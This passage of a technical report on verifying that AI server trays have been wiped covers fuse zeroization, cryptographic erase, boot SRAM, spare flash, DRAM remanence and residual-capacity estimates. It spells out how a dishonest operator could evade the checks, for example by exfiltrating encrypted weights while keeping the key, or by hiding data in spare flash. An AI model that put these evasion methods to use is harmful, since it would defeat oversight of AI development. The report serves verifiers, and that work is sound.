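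The count also comes only from the chip itself. OpenTitan describes it as the only way for firmware to confirm the result, and says it works only if nobody has tampered with the chip. The function covers only the four secret partitions, which make up 256 of the 16,384 bytes. ZeroRISC left out the life-cycle partition because the chip would be unusable without it.

Caliptra performs zeroization in its "Scrap" state, which a chip can enter from any other state without a password. A chip can only move forward through its life-cycle states, so a scrapped chip can never return to service.

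### Microchip's zeroization certificate

Microchip offers stronger evidence of erasure for its PolarFire chips, whose circuits the buyer can configure. Its *Zeroization Flow* describes a procedure that repeatedly erases and programs memory, then checks the result. If the check fails, the chip repeats the procedure, and if the power fails, it resumes when it next starts. The procedure mainly erases flash memory, not fuses, so the chip can sometimes be used again.

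The user then sends the chip a challenge and receives a certificate. According to Microchip's *Zeroization*, the certificate contains the chip's serial number, a digest of the erased memory and a nonce (a fresh value chosen by the user). The nonce rules out reuse of an old certificate, as in attestation, and the serial number ties the certificate to one chip.

| Procedure | What it destroys | What remains | Use of the chip afterwards |
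|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan zeroization | Four secret partitions | Settings, public keys, life-cycle state | None in its old role, because its root keys are gone |
| Caliptra "Scrap" | Secrets in the fuses | Life-cycle state | None |
| Microchip "Like New" | The user's data and keys | Factory keys and data, permanent locks | Can be programmed like a new chip |
| Microchip "Non Recoverable" | The user's data and keys, factory keys and data, device certificate | Permanent locks | Returns the zeroization certificate and nothing else |

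The certificate is close to what a verifier wants from an erasure proof, since it answers a fresh challenge about a particular device. But the chip checks its own memory, so a chip that misreports its contents or a stolen key would be enough to produce a false certificate. The verifier can therefore rely on the certificate only as far as it trusts Microchip and the chip's protection against tampering.

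If a tray contained a chip that supports a "Like New" reset, a weekly wipe could include that reset, but someone would have to reprogram the chip each time. Fuses can be zeroized only once, so zeroization suits trays leaving the agreement permanently.

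## Secret keys that survive the wipe

A wipe that fills 1.7 TB of memory can still leave a 32-byte key in a tray's fuses. The 70 GB model from the earlier examples is about 2.2 billion times larger than the key, but even a key this small matters because it can decrypt any amount of other data.

### What a 32-byte key can do

Suppose the prover trains a forbidden model during the week and encrypts the 70 GB of weights with a 32-byte key held in one of the tray's security chips. It then moves the encrypted weights to a storage server outside the boundary. The wipe fills the tray's memory and drives, so only the key survives inside the boundary, and the prover passes every challenge. After the tray reconnects, the prover copies the encrypted weights back, the chip decrypts them and training resumes with nothing lost.

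If the only copy of the ciphertext was on the tray's own drives and the wipe overwrote it, the surviving key has nothing left to decrypt. If the prover picked the key at random, it contains no information about the weights. A dishonest prover could at most have stored 32 bytes of other data in the key's place.

In the first case, the prover could also have moved the weights out and back unencrypted, but an inspector who opened the file might have recognised them. Encrypted weights look like random data, so an inspector could not tell them from an encrypted customer backup.

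The key in the chip may not be the only copy, either. A 32-byte key can be written on a slip of paper as 64 letters and digits, so wiping the key store does not guarantee that the prover has lost the key.

A surviving key therefore helps the prover only if all the conditions in this table hold. Removing one of them is enough.

| Condition | Control that removes it | Main weakness of the control |
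|---|---|---|
| The ciphertext still exists after the wipe | Fill every large store inside the boundary and check what leaves it | One missed drive can hold 70 GB |
| The ciphertext can return to the device | Check incoming data, people and equipment | Encrypted data may pass as ordinary traffic |
| The device can decrypt it | Destroy or replace the key, or limit what the chip does with it | The prover may have another copy of the key |

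Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps, which help with the first two conditions. For the third, the verifier should ask what each key is for. Nearly a quarter of Caliptra's fuse map holds hashes of public keys, which can check signatures but cannot decrypt anything.

### What a random seed can regenerate

A prover could also keep a short random seed in the fuses, like the one that generates the fill in samdorey's erasure proof, and later expand it into terabytes of data. The prover would need no ciphertext, only the program that expands the seed, which it could load after the wipe as ordinary software. But it can recover only data that such a program produces, such as a synthetic dataset or a model's random starting weights. If a wipe deletes this data, the prover loses only the time it takes to generate it again.

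Trained weights cannot be regenerated from a seed alone. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to fit the training data. A seed can fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, but each adjustment also depends on the data and on all the earlier adjustments. To recreate the model, the prover has to repeat the whole calculation with the same data, which will take thousands of chips several months if the original training did. The result may still differ slightly, because chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

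The prover also cannot search for another seed that a fast program would expand directly into the finished weights. A given program can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different files from a 32-byte seed. A 70 GB file has 560 billion bits, so there are 2 to the power of 560 billion possible files of that size. The chance that a program written without knowledge of the model can produce it is effectively zero. A program written to produce that model would have to contain most of the information in it, and the verifier would have to look for the program instead.

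The prover can save work by keeping more than a seed. Some methods of fine-tuning an existing model reduce each step to a seed and a single number. A log of these numbers lets the prover rebuild the fine-tuned model from the original without repeating the most compute-intensive part of training. The log grows with every step, and the verifier has to count its bytes. The prover also needs access to the original model after the wipe.

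### Erasing data by destroying its key

Cryptographic erase makes an encrypted file unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. It is most practical on self-encrypting drives, which encrypt the data they store and do not let the user turn encryption off. A cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second, according to NIST's July 2025 draft of its revised sanitization guidelines. By comparison, filling samdorey's 1 TB drive took more than an hour and a half.

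NIST published the final version, SP 800-88 Revision 2, in September 2025. For most other erasure techniques, it refers readers to outside standards, but it still gives its own guidance on cryptographic erase. The July draft advises owners to consider the method when:

- they encrypted all the data before storing it on the drive, including any virtual copies;
- they know where the drive keeps the encryption key and can erase that place properly;
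- they erase every copy of the key;
- they can also erase any "wrapping" key, which is a key that encrypts the data key;
- they can identify and use the drive's commands for the operation.

The draft rules the method out if the owner stored sensitive data on the drive and later turned on encryption without first wiping the drive, or if the owner does not know whether this happened. If backup copies of the key exist, or a third party holds one, the owner should not trust the method without high confidence in how and where those copies were kept.

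In its notice about the final version, NIST says it expanded the types of key owners may use for cryptographic erase, added guidance on zeroizing keys, and clarified when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. BitRaser, an erasure software vendor, reports that the final version calls for at least 128-bit security strength and a detailed record of each operation.

Destroying most of a key is not always enough. NIST's glossary defines key destruction as leaving no recoverable information about the key's value. If 24 of the 32 bytes survive, the prover has to try at most 2⁶⁴ values to find the rest. At the rate samdorey measured for hashes, this would take one processor about 14,000 years, but 100,000 processors less than two months. This is another reason to keep the allowance for defective fuses small.

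### Why a destroyed key convinces a verifier less

An owner disposing of a drive can meet NIST's conditions by keeping records of when encryption was on and whether anyone backed up the key. The verifier must rely on the prover's account of both. Even if the verifier could watch a chip destroy a key, it could not tell whether the prover had copied the key earlier, because copying leaves no trace in the original. The prover could also have derived the key from a memorized phrase, and could then recreate it without keeping a copy for the verifier to find.

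Because the ciphertext stays in place, a verifier who does not accept that the key is gone has to count all the drive's capacity as residual.

Cloud providers have a milder version of this problem. According to the Open Compute Project's L.O.C.K. specification (OCP, 2025), cloud providers do not generally trust cryptographic erase and destroy used drives by default. Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm to make key management in self-encrypting drives more secure and transparent.

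In L.O.C.K., a Caliptra root of trust inside the drive manages the keys. The drive's own firmware can request that Caliptra load a data key but can never access the key itself. All the data keys depend on an "epoch key", which Caliptra derives from two secrets. The drive's firmware stores one secret in flash, and the other comes from a seed in the fuses that only Caliptra's hardware can access. Destroying either secret makes all the encrypted data on the drive unreadable, and Caliptra can then report the erasure.

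Under L.O.C.K., the drive combines any key the server supplies with an internal secret before encrypting anything, so a copy of that key left on the server is not enough to read the drive later. L.O.C.K. can also require an access key from another party, which the drive never stores permanently.

In principle, the verifier could be that other party. It could destroy its own access key at each wipe and would know that it had made no copy. It would still have to trust that the drive had used the access key to protect the data and had not saved it. L.O.C.K.'s threat model covers thieves with the abilities of a nation-state, but L.O.C.K. is designed to protect the data on the drive, whereas the verifier worries about an owner who wants to keep that data. Under Cankaya's threat model, the verifier could rely on the drive only if the verifier's own country had made and assembled the chips. The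 prover might then refuse to store confidential data on the drive.

### Keys that a device needs for attestation

A device's attestation reports are useful only while its signing key stays secret. CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to root its signed reports in random data unique to each device. A verifier that read this secret to check that it was only a key could forge the device's reports and fabricate evidence of cheating, so the prover would have good reason to refuse. Reading the secret could also expose the prover's data, because L.O.C.K. derives some of its storage keys from it.

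Erasing the secret would mean one fewer key survives the wipe, but the device could no longer produce attestation reports that trace back to that secret. In a L.O.C.K. drive, all the encrypted data would also become unreadable. Routine erasure avoids this conflict because the epoch key has a separate fuse seed, which the drive can destroy while keeping its identity.

A correctly signed attestation report shows that whoever answered has the key, but not that the key exists only in that device or that the key store contains nothing else. Write locks on the fuses can rule out added data, but they don't show whether the old secret can still decrypt any accessible data.

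### Keys that come from manufacturing variation

Some chips regenerate their root key instead of storing it. They use a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny, random differences between chips. A common type uses SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way every time because their transistors are never perfectly matched, and the pattern differs from chip to chip.

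A few cells give a different result at each start, so the chip cannot use the raw pattern as a key. During set-up, the chip or its manufacturer calculates "helper data", which lets the chip correct these errors and derive the same key each time. Flash memory or fuses usually hold the helper data. In a sound design, it reveals too little for anyone to calculate the key without the chip.

The prover cannot choose the start-up pattern, so it cannot use the PUF to carry a message from one week to the next, and the PUF adds nothing to the residual capacity. But overwriting the SRAM does not remove the key, because the chip regenerates it at the next start. If the prover can still access the ciphertext, a key from a PUF is as useful to it as one stored in fuses.

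Deleting the helper data prevents the chip from regenerating the key, and in some designs new helper data produces a new key. But helper data is not secret, and the prover may have kept a copy. If the chip accepts the old data again, it can regenerate the old key. The verifier should compare the helper data with an earlier record, as with other device-specific flash contents, and count its bytes if the verifier cannot read them.

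### Options for the verifier

The verifier can leave the keys alone and control the ciphertext instead. Attestation then keeps working, and the approach is effective even if the prover has another copy of the key. But the prover may have legitimate reasons to send encrypted data across the boundary, so the verifier would need a rule that the prover must be able to decrypt any such data for an audit. Cankaya proposes running audits inside the monitored facility and not letting confidential data leave it, even encrypted. The audits would then not create a stream of ciphertext that could carry a model out.

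Replacing keys at each wipe makes old ciphertext useless to a prover that has no copy of the old key. Replacing a key in flash is easy, but write-once fuses run out. If each new seed takes 32 bytes, weekly replacement uses 1,664 bytes a year, nearly half of Caliptra's fuse map. The prover must not choose the new key alone, since it could keep 32 bytes of data through the wipe by using them as the key. The prover and verifier could each contribute random numbers. OCP allows the server to add randomness to Caliptra's generator, but the verifier would have to trust the chip to use it.

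The verifier can also stop relying on device keys as evidence. Cankaya does not accept PUFs or hardware signing keys as the only defence against tampering, and also relies on physical monitoring. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, are more hopeful about security features built into AI chips, but they too list protection against physical attacks by states as an open challenge. A verifier that does not use attestation no longer needs to preserve the signing keys, though the device may need other keys to start or to read its drives.

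| Option | Does it work if the prover has a copy of the key? | Effect on attestation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the keys and control the ciphertext | Yes | None | Checking all data that crosses the boundary |
| Replace the keys at each wipe | No | A new signing key needs a new certificate | Fuse space and trust in the chip |
| Stop relying on device keys | Only if the verifier also controls the ciphertext | The verifier does without it | Guards, sensors and inspections |

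Between hostile states, the verifier should deal with the ciphertext first, because the verifier can never rule out a second copy of the key. Replacing keys where that is easy gives some protection against ciphertext that the other controls missed.

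## Boot SRAM, the wiping program's own memory, and spare flash

A wiping program on a tray's main processors can fill almost all the memory that has an address. It misses the memory in use during the wipe, including its own, and the part of each flash drive that has no address. Both are rewritable, so a prover could keep old data in them. The memory in use may total about 1 GiB in a tray, and a power cut clears it. The flash without addresses may total 1 TB, and it keeps its contents without power.

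### Boot SRAM and the controllers inside a GPU

A chip cannot use its DRAM as soon as it powers on, because its start-up code first has to set up the connection. Until then, the code works in boot SRAM, a small memory on the chip. The single-board computer used in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025), for example, has 192 KB of on-chip SRAM.

An SRAM cell keeps its value as long as it has power. In a warm restart, a reset signal sends the processor back to its first instruction while the power stays on. The boot SRAM therefore keeps its old contents, except where the start-up code or a special clearing circuit overwrites them. A verifier who sees a tray restart cannot conclude from this that its boot SRAM is clean.

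GPUs contain several small processors with their own working memory. Gu and colleagues describe three in the H100: the security processor and system processor, which take part in secure boot, and another that handles tasks such as decrypting incoming data. NVIDIA publishes so little about them that Gu and colleagues had to infer their roles from patents and intercepted messages. A verifier would have to ask NVIDIA how much memory each one has. The wiping program cannot simply fill the system processor's memory, because the GPU's driver needs that processor to keep running during the wipe.

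Caches are a smaller problem if the wiping program is honest, because the fill passes through them on its way to main memory and pushes out their old contents. A dishonest program might keep the fill out of part of a cache, so unless the power is cut, the verifier should count the caches' full capacity as memory that could survive the wipe.

### What a full power cut settles

Under certain conditions, a full power cut clears boot SRAM, controller memory, caches and registers together. The verifier does not need to know how large they are, or even that they all exist, so a power cut is the best way to clear the many volatile stores in the inventory whose size is unknown.

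The whole tray has to lose power, because the BMC keeps running after the operating system shuts down and the main processors are off. A technician has to disconnect the tray from the rack's supply and remove any battery. Some charge still remains in the power supply's capacitors. In the tests on ordinary computers reported in *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2*, the firmware company 3mdeb started timing only when the power light went out, because this charge kept the board running for a moment.

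The prover must also have no time to save anything. If it knows when the cut will come, it can copy 1 GiB of old data from unfilled memory to a drive just before it. At 4,000 MB per second, the initial speed of samdorey's test drive, this takes about a quarter of a second. The copy overwrites some of the verifier's data on the drive, but the prover can recalculate it after the restart.

To prevent this, the verifier should control the switch and cut the power without warning while the challenges are still running. The drives have to be full of the verifier's data at that moment, and the prover loses whatever it has in volatile memory. The drives hold no files that anyone needs, so the corruption that an abrupt cut can cause on a working server doesn't matter here. The charge in the power supply may still keep the tray running for some hundredths of a second. A drive at the same speed could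 write 80 MB in 20 milliseconds, so the verifier should measure this delay on a reference tray and count what the drives could save in that time.

As with the firmware check, the boundary has to stay isolated until the verifier has finished with the non-volatile stores.

### The wiping program's own memory

If the tray stays powered, the verifier has to count the memory that the wiping program and its operating system occupy. samdorey's Raspberry Pi trial wiped more than 1,900 MB of 2 GB, which leaves less than 100 MB unwiped. If the board's memory is 2 GiB (2,147 million bytes) rather than 2 GB, the remainder could be almost 250 MB.

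The remainder should not grow in proportion to the memory, since a program that wipes 1.7 TB does not need 850 times as much code as one that wipes 2 GB. samdorey projects a remainder of less than 1 GiB for large systems, and 1 GiB is about 0.06% of a GB200 tray's volatile memory. The Raspberry Pi trial could not test how much the GPU drivers would add, because the board has no NVIDIA GPU.

The prover loads a minimal operating system image over the network for the wipe and can load the normal system afterward. samdorey compares this with memtest, a small program that people start instead of the operating system to test a computer's memory.

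The hashing also needs working space, which the developers reduced by labelling in place. To calculate a block of the fill, the program writes the block's number and a list of the earlier blocks it depends on into the location where the finished block will go. It then calculates the hash and overwrites this information with the result, so this step needs no separate space. Splitting the memory into chunks with smaller graphs also reduces each processor thread's working space, and on the GPU several threads share one graph.

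The wiping program could in principle also wipe the memory it occupies by making a second pass from another location. It would fill everything outside itself, copy itself into memory it had just filled, and then fill its original location. This is useful to an owner who wants to leave no old data behind, but it does not convince a verifier, because a dishonest program could take hidden data along when it moves. Every location would then have been overwritten at some point, but the new data would never have filled all of them at the same time.

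So the verifier needs evidence of what the remaining memory contains while all other memory is full. As with firmware, a cheater could defeat a checksum of the agreed program by compressing the program.

### Checking small memories by timing

Doku and Dinda combine a checksum with a precise time limit. Their system, TrustCheckpoints, is meant to show that a small device has returned to a known state without relying on secret keys. It works as follows:

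1. On a trusted device of the same type, the owner records an image of the memory and measures how long the checksum takes.
2. The device under test loads this image, and the verifier sends it fresh random numbers.
3. The device calculates a checksum over every word of its SRAM, including the checksum program, in a random order. It repeats this 500 times.
4. A separate microcontroller measures the total time, and the verifier checks both the time and the result.

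The checksum is a polynomial:

H = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) × xⁱ mod p

Here vᵢ is a word of memory, sᵢ is a number calculated from the verifier's random numbers, x is another random number, p is a large prime, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Two different memory contents give the same result with probability at most 1/(p − 1).

If the device has replaced even one word, it has to keep the original in slower memory and fetch it in every round. Each fetch adds a very small delay, and these delays accumulate over 500 fetches.

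Honest runs took 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.185 milliseconds. An attack that swapped one word with DRAM in each round added about 4 milliseconds, and one that used a faster memory on the board added about 1 millisecond. Doku and Dinda ran each case 50 times. All three of their statistical tests detected every attack, though one wrongly flagged 9% of honest runs in one comparison.

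They also ran one round over the SRAM and all 4 GB of DRAM, which took about 28 minutes, or about seven minutes per GiB. The evidence at this scale is weaker because one of the two statistical tests did not separate honest from altered runs at the usual 5% level (p = 0.097). Doku and Dinda therefore prefer to check the SRAM first, then have the verified program there check the image in DRAM and clear the rest.

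A checksum of the remainder would also be harder to cheat during a wipe, because all the tray's other memory would be full of the verifier's data and the prover would have nowhere to put the words it displaced. It would have to make room mainly by compression. Doku and Dinda reduce that risk by storing the image in compressed form, and they suggest filling unused space with random values.

The method's assumptions are harder to meet. Doku and Dinda consider an attacker who can change any software on the device but not the hardware. But a prover owns the hardware and might run the processor faster to hide the extra work. The method also needs a fixed clock rate and no interruptions from other devices. Doku and Dinda expect particular trouble on modern x86 processors, which many servers use, because outsiders cannot inspect the firmware and it can interrupt any program.

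Timing a GPU requires a different program, because thousands of threads run at once and a cheater could use any idle part of the chip. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) presents a checksum function that occupies the whole of NVIDIA's A100. The A100 has 108 processing units, each with 65,536 registers of 4 bytes, or about 28 MB in total. The function runs 2,048 threads on each unit and gives each thread 32 registers, which uses all of them. An altered function that needed more registers would have to use slower memory, with a delay of about 30 clock cycles instead of 4.

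The first version took 0.4941 seconds on average. When Ivanov and colleagues added a single no-op instruction to the loop, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds, above their alarm threshold of 0.4964. However, this version does not protect against a cheater who runs an altered copy of the function while calculating the checksum over an intact copy elsewhere.

The protected version changes its own instructions as it runs. The GPU could not load the changed instructions fast enough and reached only 75% of its peak speed, which leaves spare capacity that a cheater could use. Another variant ran the GPU at full speed, but an AMD server processor then needed 497 seconds to calculate the expected result. Ivanov and colleagues considered this impractical, although eight minutes would be acceptable for a weekly wipe.

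SAGE's checksum covers its own code and a small buffer. It also overwrites the registers, but it does not reach the memory of the GPU's small controllers. SAGE also relies on the GPU's driver and on a protected area inside an Intel processor, which acts as the verifier. A verifier who follows Cankaya's threat model can trust neither the driver nor the protected area.

Cankaya also notes that most timing methods need a measuring device close to the memory they test, and that one per server would be expensive. An unannounced power cut covers more volatile memory with less equipment. Timing checks are mainly worth considering when the trays have to stay powered, and neither system has yet been shown to work on an AI server whose owner is the suspect.

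### Spare flash

The drives' spare area is a much larger gap. Geldman and Hatfield, who work for the drive makers Kioxia and Seagate, say that this extra flash can also make a drive faster, and that the computer cannot access it or the blocks that the drive has retired.

A spare area of 7% is a reasonable starting assumption. Memory chips usually come in binary sizes, while drive makers advertise decimal ones. A binary gigabyte has 2³⁰ bytes, about 7.4% more than a decimal gigabyte. A drive with 1,024 binary gigabytes of flash, sold as 1,024 decimal gigabytes, therefore has about 7% to spare. At that rate, 15 TB of drives have 1.05 TB of spare flash, enough for 15 copies of the 70 GB model from the earlier examples.

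The share can be higher. A drive that contains 4,096 binary gigabytes of flash and offers 3.84 TB has spare flash equal to 14.5% of the capacity it offers. The verifier should therefore look up the capacity of the flash chips, as with any other part in the inventory.

| Store | Capacity | Compared with 1.05 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Spare flash at 14.5% of 15 TB | 2.2 TB | About twice as large |
| Spare flash at 7% of 15 TB | 1.05 TB | The same |
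| Projected memory of the wiping program and operating system | Less than 1 GiB | About 1,000 times smaller |
| All non-volatile memory on BCM's server board | 146 MB | About 7,000 times smaller |
| OpenTitan's whole fuse map | 16 KB | About 64 million times smaller |

Old data reaches the spare area in normal use. When the computer rewrites an address, the drive's controller puts the new data in a fresh block and marks the old block as free. The old copy remains until the controller erases it.

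In *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues demonstrated the problem by reading the flash chips directly. They found that overwriting a drive's whole address range twice usually removed the data, but not always. They also found that some manufacturers had implemented their drives' built-in erase commands incorrectly.

A prover can use leftover data only if it can recover it, which would take altered drive firmware, help from the manufacturer or direct access to the chips. Most companies would find this difficult, but the prover in Cankaya's threat model may have a drive maker's help, so the verifier cannot rely on that difficulty to exclude the spare area. Cankaya lists evasion through leftover flash as an open research question.

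samdorey estimates that most 1 TB drives use about 30 GB of their flash as a fast cache for recent data. This cache may overlap with the spare area, which is another reason to start from the total capacity of the chips. Some drives also have a small DRAM buffer. A power cut normally clears it, but many data centre drives have capacitors that let them save the buffer to flash first.

### The Sanitize command

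Current data centre drives use NVMe, a standard set of commands for flash storage. One of these commands, Sanitize, has to cover all current and former user data, including data in caches, unallocated space and the spare area, according to *Is the Data Really Gone?*, a presentation by Hands, Geldman and Hatfield for the storage industry association SNIA. Sanitize does not remove the drive's firmware or logs.

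The standard has three methods, and a drive may support only some of them:

- **Block erase** returns the flash to its blank state in large blocks.
- **Overwrite** writes a fixed pattern everywhere. This wears out flash.
- **Crypto erase** replaces only the drive's encryption key, so it is no use to a verifier.

The Kioxia drive in Hands and colleagues' example supports block erase but neither of the other two Sanitize methods. Geldman and Hatfield explain that a drive returns errors to read and write commands while Sanitize runs. If the power fails, the drive resumes the operation when it restarts.

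In August 2025, NVM Express, the organisation behind the standard, announced an option to sanitize one section of a drive at a time. This option uses crypto erase, so it does not help with a memory wipe either.

The prover should run a block erase first and then fill the drive with the verifier's data. If the drive carries out the erase correctly, no old data remains in the spare area. But this is hard to verify, because the report of success comes from the drive's own firmware.

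Reading the drive after a wipe gives only limited evidence that the flash was erased. A block erase can also destroy the error-correction data that the drive needs for a normal read, so the drive may return an error or a standard pattern instead of the flash's actual contents. *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (Suhler, 2024) describes a new state that a drive can enter after Sanitize, in which it returns data despite such errors. A common Linux tool already supports this state, according to Arch Linux's *NVME-SANITIZE(1)*.

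This helps an owner who wants to check a drive before selling it. It adds little for a verifier, because in the new state the computer can still read only by address. The erasure proof already covers those addresses, and the computer still can't read the spare area because it has no addresses.

Hands and colleagues distinguish verification, a practical check of each drive's results, from validation, which tests whether the manufacturer implemented the command correctly. Validation requires outside experts to review the design and take apart drives that the owner is willing to sacrifice. A verifier could do something similar with a random sample of the prover's drives, ideally taken after the block erase and before the fill. Raw flash contents are hard to interpret because the drive encodes them and mixes user data with its own records. Right after a block erase, though, the experts would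 mainly need to check that the blocks are blank, and only the areas for firmware and logs would need closer study.

As with trays, a sample can miss a single altered drive. A 3.84 TB drive with a 7% spare area has about 270 GB of spare flash, enough for three copies of the 70 GB model. The verifier should count the whole spare area of every drive unless it trusts the drives' firmware or keeps the drives outside the boundary.

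### Traces in memory after power-off

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away gradually when the power goes off, so someone who restores the power quickly may be able to read part of the old contents.

3mdeb measured the loss on 12 ordinary DDR4 and DDR5 memory modules at a room temperature of about 18 to 19 °C. The testers wrote a known pattern, switched the computer off, and counted the changed bits after it restarted. When half the bits have changed, the data is no better than random. Most modules had lost all useful data within about three seconds, and the three desktop DDR5 modules lost it immediately. One 4 GB Kingston module kept some of its contents for up to two minutes, although a larger module from the same product family lost its contents almost at once.

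A buyer looking for passwords might give up on memory in which a tenth of the bits are wrong, but a prover can prepare. It can store its data with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a reader can repair errors. If each bit changes independently with probability p, the most that such a code can carry is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per cell

The table applies this limit to the Kingston module's error rates and to 1 GiB of unwiped memory.

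| Time without power | Changed bits | Most that 1 GiB could still carry |
|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | 0.13% | 1.06 GB |
| 20 seconds | 5.78% | 0.73 GB |
| 80 seconds | 47.52% | 1.9 MB |
| 120 seconds | 49.51% | 74 KB |

The true limit could be higher, because the errors are not fully random. On some bits, 3mdeb found more changes in one direction than in the other, and a prover could exploit this pattern. Cooling the memory also slows the loss. 3mdeb ran each series only once and did not test HBM or the LPDDR5X in a GB200 tray. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* recommends waiting two minutes before leaving a switched-off computer unattended. Waiting ten minutes would give a verifier more margin with little added delay.

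Recovering data from DRAM takes little equipment but must be done quickly. The prover would have to restore power within seconds or minutes and start firmware that does not overwrite the memory. Servers with error-correcting memory normally overwrite all of it at start-up, which prevented 3mdeb from getting usable results on a Supermicro server. The prover could change that firmware, but could not shorten the time without power if inspectors control the power switch. It also cannot unplug the HBM and move it to another machine, because HBM is inside the accelerator's package. After an erasure proof, most of the decaying memory holds the verifier's data.

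Without power, SRAM loses its stored values quickly at room temperature, but it can keep a much fainter trace of them. Transistors age slightly while they hold the same value for a long time, and this can change a cell's start-up value. A PUF uses these start-up values to produce a key. Neither a power cut nor an overwrite fully reverses the ageing.

Reading such an imprint requires capturing the start-up pattern before any software writes to the memory, and usually repeating this many times to separate the imprint from random variation. For caches and registers inside a processor, this would take special firmware or laboratory access to the chip's test interface. The old value must also have stayed in the same cells for a long time, which is plausible for a key but not for model weights that pass through a cache in microseconds.

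A prover could deliberately age a chip to leave a stronger trace than normal use does. A cautious upper limit is still one bit per SRAM cell, or 192 KB for the boot SRAM of the board that Doku and Dinda tested. For the A100's registers, the limit would be about 28 MB, less than 0.003% of the spare flash in one tray.

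## Calculating how much could survive and what it could hold

The fill, the firmware checks, the fuse readings and the power cut each deal with part of a tray. To judge the wipe as a whole, the verifier has to add up what they missed. For one tray, the residual capacity R is

R = U + s + X − V

- U is the size of every listed store, or part of a store, that the fill did not cover.
- s is the sampling slack, (4.6/c) × S bytes for c challenges over S filled bytes at 99% detection.
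- X is the size of any stores missing from the inventory.
- V is the part of U that the verifier has dealt with in another way. It may have compared every byte with an agreed image, shown that nobody could write there during the period, or cleared a volatile store by cutting the power.

The verifier cannot measure X. It can enter zero after a thorough inspection, but a single mistake may exceed the rest of the sum. Underestimating a chip's capacity has the same effect as overlooking a chip. For the four GPUs in the newer GB300 tray, NVIDIA gives 720 GB of HBM in one document, while Lenovo gives 1.15 TB for its own version. If Lenovo's figure is right and the verifier asks for only 720 GB, the proof does not cover 430 GB, enough for six copies of the 70 GB model from the earlier examples.

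### One GB200 tray in three cases

NVIDIA's GB200 system user guide (2025) lists four 3.84 TB cache drives and one 1.92 TB boot drive per tray, or 17.28 TB in total. samdorey's figure of 15 TB is close to the total for the cache drives alone. The main copy of the training data is on shared storage outside the rack. The cache drives hold local copies of the data and sometimes temporary checkpoints, which are saved states of a training run.

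A tray therefore doesn't need its drives during a wipe. But an undeclared training run would probably leave its checkpoints on them, so the prover has to wipe them separately or replace them with blank ones.

Some large flash stores remain in the tray after the drives are pulled. The tray has two BlueField-3 cards, and NVIDIA's guide to them lists a 40 GB flash store and a 128 GB solid-state drive on the board. NVIDIA gives the same two sizes for the B3140H, a smaller model. Each card also has 16 or 32 GB of working memory and about 670 MB of flash for firmware and settings.

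The calculation for the tray rests on these assumptions:

- The wiping program runs on the main processors and fills everything they can address except 1 GiB. It does not reach the memory of the BlueField cards.
- The verifier sends 10,000 challenges. Calculating the expected answers takes about 2.4 hours at samdorey's hash rate.
- All flash behind a controller has a spare area of 7%.
- The BMC and the HMC each have an 8 GB flash store, like the BMC in Dell's XE8545. The other firmware chips outside the BlueField cards total 1 GB, and the controllers' working memory, caches and registers total 3 GB. These are allowances for undocumented sizes.
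- The inspection found no unlisted store, so X is zero.
- In the third case, technicians cut the power before they read the firmware chips, which also clears the volatile memory.

| Store | Drives present | Drives removed | Drives removed, firmware read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled volatile memory | 68 GB | 68 GB | 0 |
| Spare area of the drives | 1,210 GB | 0 | 0 |
| BlueField flash storage | 360 GB | 360 GB | 360 GB |
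| Firmware flash | 19 GB | 19 GB | 1 GB |
| Fuses and key stores | Under 1 MB | Under 1 MB | Under 1 MB |
| Sampling slack | 9 GB | 1 GB | 0 |
| **Residual capacity** | **1,666 GB** | **448 GB** | **361 GB** |

Removing the drives cuts the total by almost three quarters. Reading the firmware as well reduces it much less, because most of what remains is on the BlueField cards. A reader clipped to the pins of that storage would miss the spare blocks, which a controller hides. The 40 GB store may also hold more than its labeled capacity. It uses pSLC, which stores one bit in cells that could hold two or three, and a prover with altered controller firmware might use the remaining space.

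If a second wiping program ran on the cards' own processors and filled their flash, only the spare area would remain, about 24 GB for the two cards. If technicians removed the cards, the third case would fall to about 1 GB. The assumed 8 GB stores barely affect the first case, but they would make up nearly all of that 1 GB. A verifier therefore needs exact sizes for small chips only after it has dealt with the large stores.

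NVIDIA's configuration for the newer GB300 tray has 34 TB of drives, which doubles the spare area to about 2.4 TB, but it has only one BlueField card.

### From bytes to models

A store of R bytes holds 8R/b parameters at b bits each. Developers often compress finished models to 4 bits per parameter. At that size, ignoring a small overhead for scaling factors, 1 GiB holds about 2.1 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model takes 500 GB. The 361 GB in the third case could hold a model of about 720 billion parameters.

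A half-trained model takes more space. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every parameter. If the parameters and averages take 4 bytes each, a checkpoint needs 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for a trillion parameters. At that rate, 1 GiB holds fewer than 90 million parameters.

The verifier should not plan around the 12 TB, because a prover could store the averages less precisely, or discard them and accept a setback when training resumes. The smallest checkpoint worth keeping is between 500 GB and 12 TB, depending on how much lost training the prover can tolerate.

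### Adding up over machines

A prover can split a large model across many trays, even though none would fit within the limit of 1 GiB per tray. At 1 GiB each, the leftovers of 466 trays could hold the trillion-parameter model. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 such trays, and their leftovers add up to about 24 TiB, enough for 53 copies.

The trays used to train the model could together store it. Storing it would take 466 trays, which contain 1,864 GPUs, and a training run on 2,000 GPUs would use 500 trays.

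For n identical trays, the total is

R(total) = n × (U + X − V) + s

The sampling slack is not multiplied by n, because each altered tray must pass its own 10,000 challenges and so adds to the prover's risk of detection. To keep the overall chance of detection below 99%, the gaps across all trays must total no more than the slack of a single tray. Unfilled stores do not add to this risk, because the challenges never cover them.

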